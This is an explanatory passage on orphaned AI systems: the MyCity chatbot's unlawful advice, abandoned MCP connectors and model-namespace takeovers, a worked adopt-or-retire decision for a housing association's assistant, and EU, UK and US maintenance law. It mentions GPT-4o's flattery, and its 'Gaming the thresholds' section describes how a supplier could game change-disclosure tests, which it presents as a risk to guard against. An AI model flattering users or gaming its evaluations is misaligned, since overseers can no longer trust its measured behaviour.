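A service that is short of money can become unsafe before it closes. The company has to keep paying for computing or the service stops, but it can cut safety staff without users noticing. Meeting safety requirements is also expensive. *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed its closure on the cost and difficulty of satisfying the US Food and Drug Administration.

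Research on users' distress at losing a service is not enough to decide whether to close it, because it measures only the harm that closing does. People whom a chatbot has harmed, or would have harmed if it had stayed open, are unlikely to appear in a forum of users who miss it. The decision depends on how much harm the service does each week and whether the operator can stop the harmful part without closing the rest.

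An operator can often shut down a dangerous service immediately without cutting users off completely. If it believes its companion chatbot is dangerous to people in crisis, for example, it can stop new conversations the same day, display a staffed helpline's number in their place, and let users read and download old conversations for two months. Displaying saved text does not require running the model, so it costs little and cannot produce new harmful advice. Users still lose the chatbot without warning, but they can keep their conversations and know how to reach a person for help.

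## Systems that keep running with nobody maintaining them

Closing a service properly takes weeks of work, and an operator short of money or staff may never start. The service can then keep answering questions after its last maintainer has left. An orphaned system like this can seem healthy for months because it doesn't need any changes to keep answering.

### How a system loses its maintainers

A supplier or contractor may fail, as Embodied, the maker of the robot Moxie, did. The housing association's assistant could keep running much longer after its maker failed than Moxie did. If the contractor that built the assistant went bankrupt, the association's automatic payments to the hosting company and the model's supplier might continue, and tenants would notice nothing.

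Volunteers may stop working on a free tool. Many of the MCP servers that connect models to outside software come from programmers who have no contract with their users, so an operator may not hear that a server's author has stopped maintaining it.

The only person who understands a system may also take another job. Suppose an officer at the association built a small assistant that sorts incoming email, then left in June. The program still runs under her account. Her manager assumes the IT staff maintain it, but they have never heard of it. Relying on contractors increases this risk. New York City's technology agency hired about 50 outside firms to build MyCity, the city's online portal for services. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), the agency acknowledged that a larger in-house team would help it build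 institutional knowledge.

Finally, an operator may know about serious faults and leave the service up anyway. MyCity's chatbot is an example.

### The MyCity chatbot

New York launched a chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions. In March 2024, two non-profit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, reported that it was giving unlawful advice. It told businesses they could take workers' tips and refuse cash, and told landlords they could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers.

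New York City's mayor, Eric Adams, acknowledged the problems with the city's AI chatbot but kept it online while staff worked on them, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). The city added a warning not to use the chatbot's answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes.

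A year later, the city extended the chatbot to cover government services in general. People asked it more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025. Only 70 people rated an answer, 50 of them negatively, though unhappy users may be more likely to leave a rating. The agency claimed the chatbot was over 95% accurate. The New York City Comptroller disputed how the agency had counted and put accuracy for August at between 84.8% and 92.7%. When auditors asked the same question about business rubbish twice, the chatbot refused to answer the first time and gave a detailed answer the second. The agency had no plans to move the chatbot beyond its test stage.

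In January 2026, New York City's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and identified scrapping it as a way to save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February, 22 months after the first reports, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

City staff reviewed reports on the MyCity chatbot's answers and kept updating its data, so it was not strictly orphaned. But the city left it online while the faults remained, and this maintenance made little difference to a shop owner who got a wrong answer.

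### When fixes stop

The best measurements of neglected AI software concern MCP servers. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the official public registry in August 2026. Of these, 17,190 gave a usable address for their code on the code-sharing website GitHub, but at 2,548 of those addresses (15%) the code was no longer available. Some developers may only have moved it or made it private. Still, an operator who had installed one of these servers could keep using its copy but would find no fixes at the address it came from.

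Most of the remaining code is updated often, and half of the projects had changed within the 16 days before the count. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites research on 1,899 connectors by Hasan and colleagues, who found more weekly development than in traditional open-source software. But the registry's oldest entry was only eleven months old, so these frequent changes are weak evidence that the projects will still be maintained in their fifth year. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) describes a long tail of outdated connectors alongside the active ones.

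Connectors that run on somebody else's machine can stop working within weeks. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. If the association's booking connector stopped working, its staff would have to find another. If nobody maintained the assistant, it would lose the ability to make bookings, or tell tenants about bookings that never went through.

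It is less clear whether neglected connectors are also less secure. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers for eight kinds of weakness. After allowing for size, age and popularity, the odds of a serious finding were 1.52 times as high (95% range 1.05 to 2.21) if the author had archived the project, which usually means work on it has ended. But projects with no change in the past 180 days did not differ clearly from the rest. The scan is a weak test of neglect because it looks for careless code, which is often there from the first day, and does not check for flaws discovered since then in the libraries the code uses. It also raises many false alarms. Only 56% of the findings Kraishan checked by hand were real.

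An assistant that calls a supplier's model will at least stop, or switch to another model, when the supplier retires the old one. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) matched 5,139 code changes in public projects to retirement announcements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of the moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date, when the application had already started to fail. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones. Many developers may have learned of the retirement only when their application failed. The study leaves out projects that nobody repaired.

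An open-weight model has no end date, so a system that nobody maintains can keep running on one without security fixes for as long as somebody pays for the machine. Many of the outdated Ollama servers on the public internet may be running this way.

### Old answers in the same confident tone

If the notice period changes after the association's staff have left, and the assistant gets 50 questions about it a week, it will give about 2,600 wrong answers in a year, worded as confidently as before.

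A general warning on the page is weak protection. MyCity's chatbot, for example, contradicted its own warning. The association could instead use ordinary software to print the date of the last check under each answer, and to replace the answer with a phone number on any topic that nobody has checked for three months. This cutoff would still work after everyone responsible had left. It would sometimes block answers that were still right, so staff should set the interval based on how often the rules change.

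### Keys that stay valid

Many access keys work until somebody cancels them. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, checked 5,659 sample configurations on a public list of MCP servers. Nine contained a GitHub key, which some developers had apparently posted by mistake. Five of those keys still worked in July 2025. A stranger who found one might have been able to change the developer's code, including the server that other people install.

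Nine keys are a tiny sample, and their owners had not necessarily abandoned anything. A leaked key is a worse problem in an abandoned system because nobody is left to notice the leak and cancel the key. The association can reduce the danger by giving each system its own key, with access only to what that system needs and an expiry date a few months away. If staff forget to renew the key, the assistant will stop working, which is inconvenient when the system is still maintained but can alert staff to one that everybody has forgotten.

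### Names that somebody else can register

Programs often fetch models, tools and updates by name from a source that another organisation controls. If that organisation gives up the name, a stranger may be able to claim it and decide what those programs receive.

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish models under their account names. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that anyone could register the name of a deleted account. The two researchers, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, registered such names and uploaded replacements for models that Google's and Microsoft's AI platforms still offered to customers. On both platforms, they gained access to the environment where their replacement model ran. They also found thousands of open-source projects that relied on names anyone could take the same way.

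A model's owner can delete its Hugging Face account without causing an outage that would alert operators. If the owner only deletes the account, programs that request the model will fail. But if the owner first transfers the model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, and the programs keep working. If a stranger then registers the old name, the redirect ends and the programs receive the stranger's model.

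Connectors have the same weakness. Li and Gao searched four public lists of MCP servers in the summer of 2025 and found 516 entries that a stranger could have taken over, because the author's old account name was available. That was about 1% of the entries, though the same connector may appear in several lists. The link still worked for 304 of the 516. Kraishan later found 370 connectors that had moved to a different web host without changing their registered name. Most were probably routine moves, but neither the registry nor a user's software can distinguish a move from a takeover.

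The largest demonstration comes from software in general rather than AI. Starting in November 2024, the security company watchTowr registered about 150 abandoned names on Amazon's online storage service for a little over $400 in total. Over two months, these received more than 8 million requests, according to watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later*. Some came from government, military and bank networks, and many were for software updates. Whoever held the names could have sent back malicious programs. A 2012 security notice on CISA's website linked to one of the names.

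The 8 million figure doesn't show how many computers were at risk, because one machine that checks for updates every minute makes about 86,000 requests in two months. Amazon has since taken these names out of use, but other abandoned names may have the same problem.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend that operators fix the exact version of a model, keep a checked copy in storage they control, and search program code for names that belong to others, including in default settings and comments. After closing a service, the association should keep its storage names as well as its web address. A monthly check that each connector author's account still exists would be sensible, because GitHub releases the name of a deleted account after 90 days and a quarterly check could come too late.

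Platforms can protect many customers at once. Since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google has begun scanning daily for models whose owners have gone, and it stops customers from deploying them.

### Data that passes to a buyer

When a company fails, its users' conversations can pass to a buyer, as in the pending sale of Character.AI. Character.AI still has staff to handle export and deletion requests, but an abandoned service may have nobody who can find or delete a tenant's conversations.

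If the contractor stores the question log on its own server and goes bankrupt, the association depends on whoever takes charge of the company to return the log. The association should keep the log in its own storage from the start and give the contractor access only while the contractor is working on the system. Otherwise, it should ask for the data in writing as soon as it hears of the bankruptcy, along with confirmation that no copies remain.

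### How many there are, and whom they have harmed

Nobody appears to have counted orphaned AI systems. The surveys of MCP servers come closest, but they count entries in public lists, and some entries may have no users. The lists also leave out assistants that small organisations run on their own websites.

Evidence of harm is also limited. Researchers carried out the takeovers at Google, Microsoft and Amazon as demonstrations, which show what an attacker could do but not that anyone has been harmed. In the more ordinary cases where harm is recorded, families lost the functions of their Moxie robots, and applications stopped working until their developers replaced a retired model. MyCity's chatbot gave unlawful advice, but The Markup's reports do not identify a business that followed it.

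The small number of recorded injuries is little reassurance, because an injury is recorded only if somebody reads complaints and examines logs, and nobody does either for an abandoned system.

### Finding orphaned systems

A list of every system in use is an obvious place to start. For six years, New York's agencies have had to report the algorithmic tools they used in the previous year, and the city publishes the results, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026). But a list like this depends on somebody remembering the tool. An orphaned system is the kind most likely to be missing, so staff also need records that don't rely on anyone's memory:

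| Record | What to look for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices and card statements | Payments to model suppliers, hosting companies and web address registrars | Free tools, and anything a contractor pays for |
| Suppliers' usage reports | Keys that still send requests but that nobody recognises | Keys in a contractor's account |
| Network logs | Office computers or servers that contact a model supplier or connector | Systems that run entirely outside the office |
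| Lists of accounts and passwords | Access that belongs to people who have left | Passwords that several people share |
| The public website | Chat windows and forms that no current employee can explain | Tools that only staff use |

Tracing the email assistant whose builder left in June would take several records. The network log might show a server contacting a model supplier every few minutes, the supplier's usage report would show which key the server used, and the list of accounts would link that key to the departed officer.

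Staff should check at least 12 months of invoices and usage to catch tools used only once a year, such as the one that drafts rent letters. Each system they find needs a named owner and a deputy, listed with the date of the last check. The association should repeat the search every year and review the list whenever an employee or contractor leaves.

Staff should read a sample of what an unexplained system does before they switch it off. Switching it off to see who complains could cut off a service that people need for their safety, such as one that tenants use to report gas leaks.

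### Adopting, isolating or retiring a system

Adopting an orphaned system means that somebody takes responsibility for its upkeep. Isolating it means that staff keep it running for a limited time with fewer functions and connections. Retiring it means that they shut it down in an orderly way.

Suppose the association learns on 1 March that the contractor that built its assistant has gone bankrupt and stopped work. The assistant still answers 5,000 questions a week. The association should isolate it the same day by cancelling the contractor's passwords and keys, issuing new ones, and disconnecting the repairs calendar. Ordinary software should show the emergency number for questions about gas, fire and flooding, and pass those questions to staff. Handling 300 repair bookings a week by hand costs $1,200, at $4 each. The association should also ask to have the web address and hosting account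 transferred to its own name.

Isolation limits the damage but repairs nothing, so it needs an end date. Here that date should be 31 March, because the new notice rule takes effect in April. By then, staff need to answer four questions:

1. Does the association have a complete copy of the code, and the right to use and change it?
2. Can staff rebuild the assistant from that copy?
3. Does the rebuilt assistant pass the 60 emergency questions and 435 regression questions?
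4. Will a named person, with a deputy, take on the upkeep?

If any answer is no, the association should not adopt the assistant as it stands. If all four are yes, it can compare the weekly costs:

| Cost per week | Adopt | Retire |
|---|---|---|
| Upkeep, 561 hours a year at $30 an hour | $324 | None |
| Model answers and automated grading | $57 | None |
| Questions that staff must answer, at $4 each | $1,000 (250 questions) | $8,000 (2,000 questions) |
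| Total | $1,381 | $8,000 |

The 561 hours are the 457 estimated earlier plus two hours a week for patching, which the contractor used to do. The retirement column assumes that a booking form and a page of current rules can handle 3,000 of the 5,000 questions. Adopting the assistant costs less unless the form and page can handle more than about 93% of the questions. Retiring it at once would also be hard, because answering the remaining 2,000 questions at eight minutes each would take about 267 hours a week, or seven full-time staff.

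A lower cost can't make up for a failed emergency test. Suppose the code is complete and the rebuilt assistant passes every test question except two about gas. Staff find that the software missed both because the tenants wrote "rotten eggs" instead of "gas". They fix the software, add more questions like these, and every case then passes.

The association should then adopt the assistant if the service manager can free about 11 hours of staff time a week for it. If she cannot, the association should retire the assistant once the form, the page of rules and enough staff are in place. Until then, it should keep the assistant isolated and load new rules as they take effect. Listing an employee without giving that person the hours would leave the assistant unmaintained again.

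## Who is legally obliged to maintain a system, and for how long

The law may require the association to find those 11 hours a week, depending on what its assistant does, who sold it and when. No single law in the EU, the US or the UK covers all the upkeep an AI system needs. Most of the rules concern security flaws or injuries, and few concern ordinary wrong answers. Several of the EU's main duties have not started yet:

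| Rule | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| UK product security law | Makers of connected consumer products state how long security updates will last | 29 April 2024 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Makers report flaws that attackers are using | 11 September 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of defective products, including software, compensate people they harm | 9 December 2026 |
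| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as recruitment | Suppliers and users monitor the system | 2 December 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | Makers fix security flaws for a stated period | 11 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules | Suppliers and users monitor the system | 2 August 2028 |

The two AI Act dates are the result of a postponement in July 2026. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

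### Must I monitor the system?

Under the AI Act, who must maintain a system, and for how long, depends on whether it is high-risk. High-risk systems include those that sort job applications, assess credit or decide who qualifies for essential public benefits. As Facchini notes, the Act requires monitoring of such systems after launch. The company that supplies the system under its own name will have to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The organisation using the system will have to watch it in operation and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

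The association's assistant is probably not high-risk while it only answers questions about rent and repairs. It might become high-risk if the association used it to decide who gets publicly funded housing. Even then, the association would have to choose its own accuracy thresholds, because the Act sets no general figure.

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI. A company that significantly changes an approved product normally has to apply again, which gives it a reason not to update an ageing model. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve planned changes in advance. The company submits a list of the changes, the tests each must pass and an assessment of the risks. For example, the maker of a program that reads chest scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and to release the new version only if it misses no more tumours than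 before. An approved plan does not oblige the company to make the changes.

### Must I supply fixes?

From 11 December 2027, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will require most companies that sell hardware or software in the EU to fix security flaws without delay, normally free of charge, throughout a support period. This period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product and last at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter. Each update must also stay available for at least ten years.

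Two provisions affect patches that change a model's answers. Makers must release security fixes separately from new features where this is technically feasible, which would leave customers less to retest. But a maker can stop fixing old versions of its software if customers can move to the latest one for free and without paying to adapt their hardware or software. It is unclear whether a week spent retesting an assistant's answers would count as a cost of adapting.

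Products sold before 11 December 2027 are exempt from these duties unless someone substantially modifies them after that date. The rule applies to each unit, so identical toys bought in November 2027 and January 2028 could come with different rights. A security patch does not normally count as a substantial modification, but a new feature can if it changes the product's purpose or adds a risk the maker did not foresee. Adding open-ended conversation to an older toy might therefore bring it under the Cyber Resilience Act.

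The Act covers an online service only if a product needs it to work and the product's maker is responsible for developing it. It would not normally cover the association's website assistant. It does cover a phone app that depends on its maker's servers, as well as the servers themselves. The same chatbot could therefore be covered when people use it through an app but not when they use it through a web page. A separate EU directive sets security rules for medium-sized and large cloud companies.

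The maker of a made-to-order product and a business customer can agree that the customer will pay for security updates. A contractor could therefore quote a low price for an assistant by leaving out several years of patching, so an organisation that commissions its own software should read the contract closely.

### Must I report a flaw?

Makers already have to report flaws that attackers are using, and serious security incidents, including those in products sold years ago. They must:

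1. send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem;
2. send a fuller report within 72 hours;
3. send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or, for an incident, within a month of the second report.

Makers must also tell affected users about the problem and how to protect themselves. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the website where makers file these reports. The maker chooses a national response team to receive the report, and that team passes it to the other countries where the product is on sale.

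The 24 hours start when the maker is reasonably certain that an attack has happened, according to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026). The maker does not have to report a newly discovered flaw that nobody has exploited. Operators may therefore hear about a dangerous flaw from a researcher first, as happened with Langflow.

Because the reporting duty starts early, the maker of a toy sold in 2022 has to report the attack if attackers break into it, but the Act does not oblige the maker to fix a toy that old. If the maker never produces a fix, the 14-day deadline for its final report on the flaw never starts.

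None of this covers an ordinary fall in quality, so an assistant could give 150 extra wrong answers a week without anyone having to report it under the Act.

### Must I say when support will end?

In the UK, makers of connected consumer products must publish the minimum period for which they will supply security updates, with an end date. The law sets no minimum length, so a maker can comply by stating a short period. The EU will require disclosure as well as the five-year minimum. From December 2027, buyers must be able to see at least the month and year in which support ends, and the product must notify users when that date arrives, where technically feasible.

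The US has relied more on general consumer law. In November 2024, Federal Trade Commission staff checked the web pages of 184 connected products and found that almost 89% did not state how long the product would receive software updates. The staff warned that some manufacturers might be breaking existing rules on warranties and misleading claims, but a staff study cannot create a new legal duty.

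A maker can set an end date for security updates without promising to keep the whole product working until then. A talking toy might receive patches until 2033 but stop talking in 2030, when its maker shuts down the servers. A maker that uses a supplier's model also has to plan to replace it several times within five years, because suppliers give at most a few months' notice before retiring a model.

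### Am I liable if I stop?

A company that stops supplying updates may have to compensate people who are hurt as a result. The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. According to the Cyber Resilience Act, a lack of security updates after the sale can be such a defect. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the Directive treats developers of software, including AI systems, as manufacturers. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the Directive also covers software that people use only online.

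According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, the Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to put it into national law. An older law continues to apply to earlier products.

The Directive also covers only certain kinds of harm, namely death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property or data. A tenant who pays two weeks' unnecessary rent has suffered none of these and would have to claim under another law. A tenant injured in an explosion after the assistant mishandled a report of gas would have a stronger case. But the Directive does not treat information as a product, so a court would have to decide whether the wrong answer was a defect in the software or just bad information.

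### Three cases under EU law

| Duty | Hosted chatbot | Talking toy | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Supplier and operator, if the use is high-risk | Maker, if the toy's AI is high-risk | Whoever supplies or uses a high-risk system built on it |
| Security fixes | Maker of a phone app, for the app and the servers it needs | Maker, usually for at least five years | Company that sells a product containing it |
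| Reporting attacks | Maker of the app | Maker | Company that sells the product |
| Stating an end date | Maker of the app | Maker | Company that sells the product |
| Compensation for injury | Developer | Maker, or the importer if the maker is outside the EU | Company that sells the product |

Users of a **hosted chatbot** have the weakest protection. If the chatbot runs only on a website and its use is not high-risk, the operator can usually stop maintaining it without breaking either Act. Data protection law still requires the operator to keep users' conversations secure. Beyond that, users depend mainly on their contract with the operator and on a possible claim after somebody is hurt.

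The talking toy is subject to the strongest maintenance obligations. Internet-connected talking toys are on the Cyber Resilience Act's list of important products, which need stricter checks before sale. The online service behind the toy's voice also counts as part of the product. The 2022 proposal for the Product Liability Directive, given in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, treats a digital service as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the maker controls the service. The final Directive keeps this rule.

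The publisher of an open-weight model may have no legal duty to fix it. The Cyber Resilience Act covers free and open-source software only when its maker earns money from it. This can be unclear when a company gives away a model to attract customers to a paid service, because the Act treats an intention to make money through other services as a possible sign of commercial activity. Some open-weight licences also restrict use too heavily to qualify as open source.

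### When nobody is left to perform the duty

Suppose a company like Embodied, the maker of Moxie, sells a talking robot in the EU in January 2028, states that support will last until January 2033, and goes bankrupt in March 2030. The Cyber Resilience Act requires the company to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users before it closes. An importer or shop that learns of the closure must pass on the warning.

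Families would know that support was ending, but would not get the remaining 34 months of it. The Act only suggests that makers consider releasing their source code when support ends, and does not require them to set aside money for patches in case they go out of business. An importer who knows that the robot no longer meets the security rules must correct the fault, or withdraw or recall the product where appropriate. An importer can hardly write a patch without the source code, so the only realistic option may be a recall, which would protect children from an insecure microphone but also take away their robot.

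The shop may owe the family something under EU sales law, which makes sellers responsible for at least two years if a product depends on a continuous digital service. For a robot delivered in January 2028, that protection could end two months before the bankruptcy. If the maker was outside the EU, an injured child's family could claim compensation from the importer. If every liable company is insolvent, the Product Liability Directive allows countries to pay victims through a compensation scheme but does not require them to have one.

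The duty also does not apply when the maintainer is an unpaid volunteer. The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to people who contribute code to open-source products that are not their responsibility. Foundations and companies that provide lasting support for open-source software meant for commercial use are called stewards. From December 2027, they must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report attacks on software they help to develop. The authorities cannot fine stewards for breaking these rules.

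The Act instead places the duty on companies that sell products containing the volunteer's code. Such a company must check the code before using it, fix any flaw it finds and send the fix to the volunteer. This is sensible, because the company that earns money from the code pays for the repair. But it does not help an association that runs a free model server for its own use. If the volunteer stops work and no company sells a product containing that server, nobody is legally obliged to patch it.

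### Proposals to tie duties to changes in the model

Abraham and Bucknall criticise existing AI rules for relying on terms such as "material" or "substantial" change without clearly defining them. The European Commission has suggested a threshold based on computing power, but it mainly concerns fine-tuning. A supplier can change a system prompt or filter without coming near it. They propose three triggers:

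| Trigger | What sets it off | What the supplier must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Drift | A measurable change in answers to a large, fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, search, routing, tools, computing budget or the way the model splits up text | Record and disclose the change within a fixed time |

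Component triggers would probably help the association most. For example, a public record of Anthropic's routing change of 29 August 2025 would have given customers a possible cause to investigate when answers got worse. The triggers work best for hosted models, because the publisher of an open-weight model cannot report what others do to their copies.

Disclosure is also hard to check if suppliers can forbid testing. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause on competing products, and press reports linked the decision partly to benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or oversight. The protection might cover only non-commercial work, which could leave out a company comparing models before buying one.

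Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of AI hiring tools. Each audit is valid for up to a year, so if the supplier replaces the model after two months, the employer can rely on the old result for another ten. Facchini proposes requiring a new audit after each model change, and obliging suppliers to announce changes and identify the exact model version in every response.

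Facchini also recommends auditing whole classes of models, because some biases, such as the preference for founders from prestigious universities, persist from one model to the next. That justifies looking for the same bias in any new model, but the size of the bias varied too much between models for a class audit to replace a test of the model in use.

#### Cost

If an independent audit cost $20,000, an employer using OpenAI's chat-latest alias would have paid $80,000 to audit all four model changes between June and November 2026, compared with $20,000 for one annual audit. It would be cheaper to rerun the automated part of the audit first and hire the auditor only if the results had changed. A test of 5,400 requests, the size of each round in Facchini's first study, would cost $54 at one cent per answer.

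The cost would also push operators towards snapshots, which change less often. Audits would then stay valid for longer, but operators could end up keeping older models that are easier to attack. A rule that depends on announcements also doesn't cover unannounced changes, so an operator could use hourly near-tie checks, at about $2.20 a year, as an additional trigger.

Suppliers would also face compliance costs, and Abraham and Bucknall expect them to resist. They note that aviation, medicines and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes, but do not claim that AI carries the same risks.

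#### Gaming the thresholds

A supplier that knows the test questions can keep its answers to them steady while the rest of the model's behaviour changes. Changing the questions regularly, or giving trusted outsiders a secret set, would make this harder but not impossible, as Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge. A supplier could also divide a large change into small ones. If the threshold were five points, four successive falls of four points each would lower a score by 16 points without any single fall reaching the threshold. Comparing each version with the last one that had a full evaluation would prevent this.

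Even an honest supplier can miss a change that its tests do not measure. A trigger based on OpenAI's own evaluations, for example, would probably not have caught the flattery in GPT-4o.

#### Slower safety fixes

If the law had required a full evaluation before OpenAI could change GPT-4o's system prompt, the flattery would have continued while the tests ran. The proposed rules could instead let a supplier make an urgent fix immediately, disclose it within a day and evaluate it afterwards, much as the Cyber Resilience Act requires a quick warning followed by a full report. Suppliers could also avoid a wait for fixes they can foresee by getting them approved in advance, as the FDA allows.

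Detailed disclosure could help attackers, for instance by revealing which phrases a new filter blocks. For a similar reason, the Cyber Resilience Act lets makers delay publishing details of a fixed flaw until users have had a chance to install the patch. A supplier could likewise publish the date and type of a filter change immediately and hold back the details.

An exception for urgent fixes needs a deadline for the later evaluation, or suppliers could label any change a safety fix and never test it. Safety fixes can also block legitimate questions, so the association would want to know about a new filter before it affected tenants.
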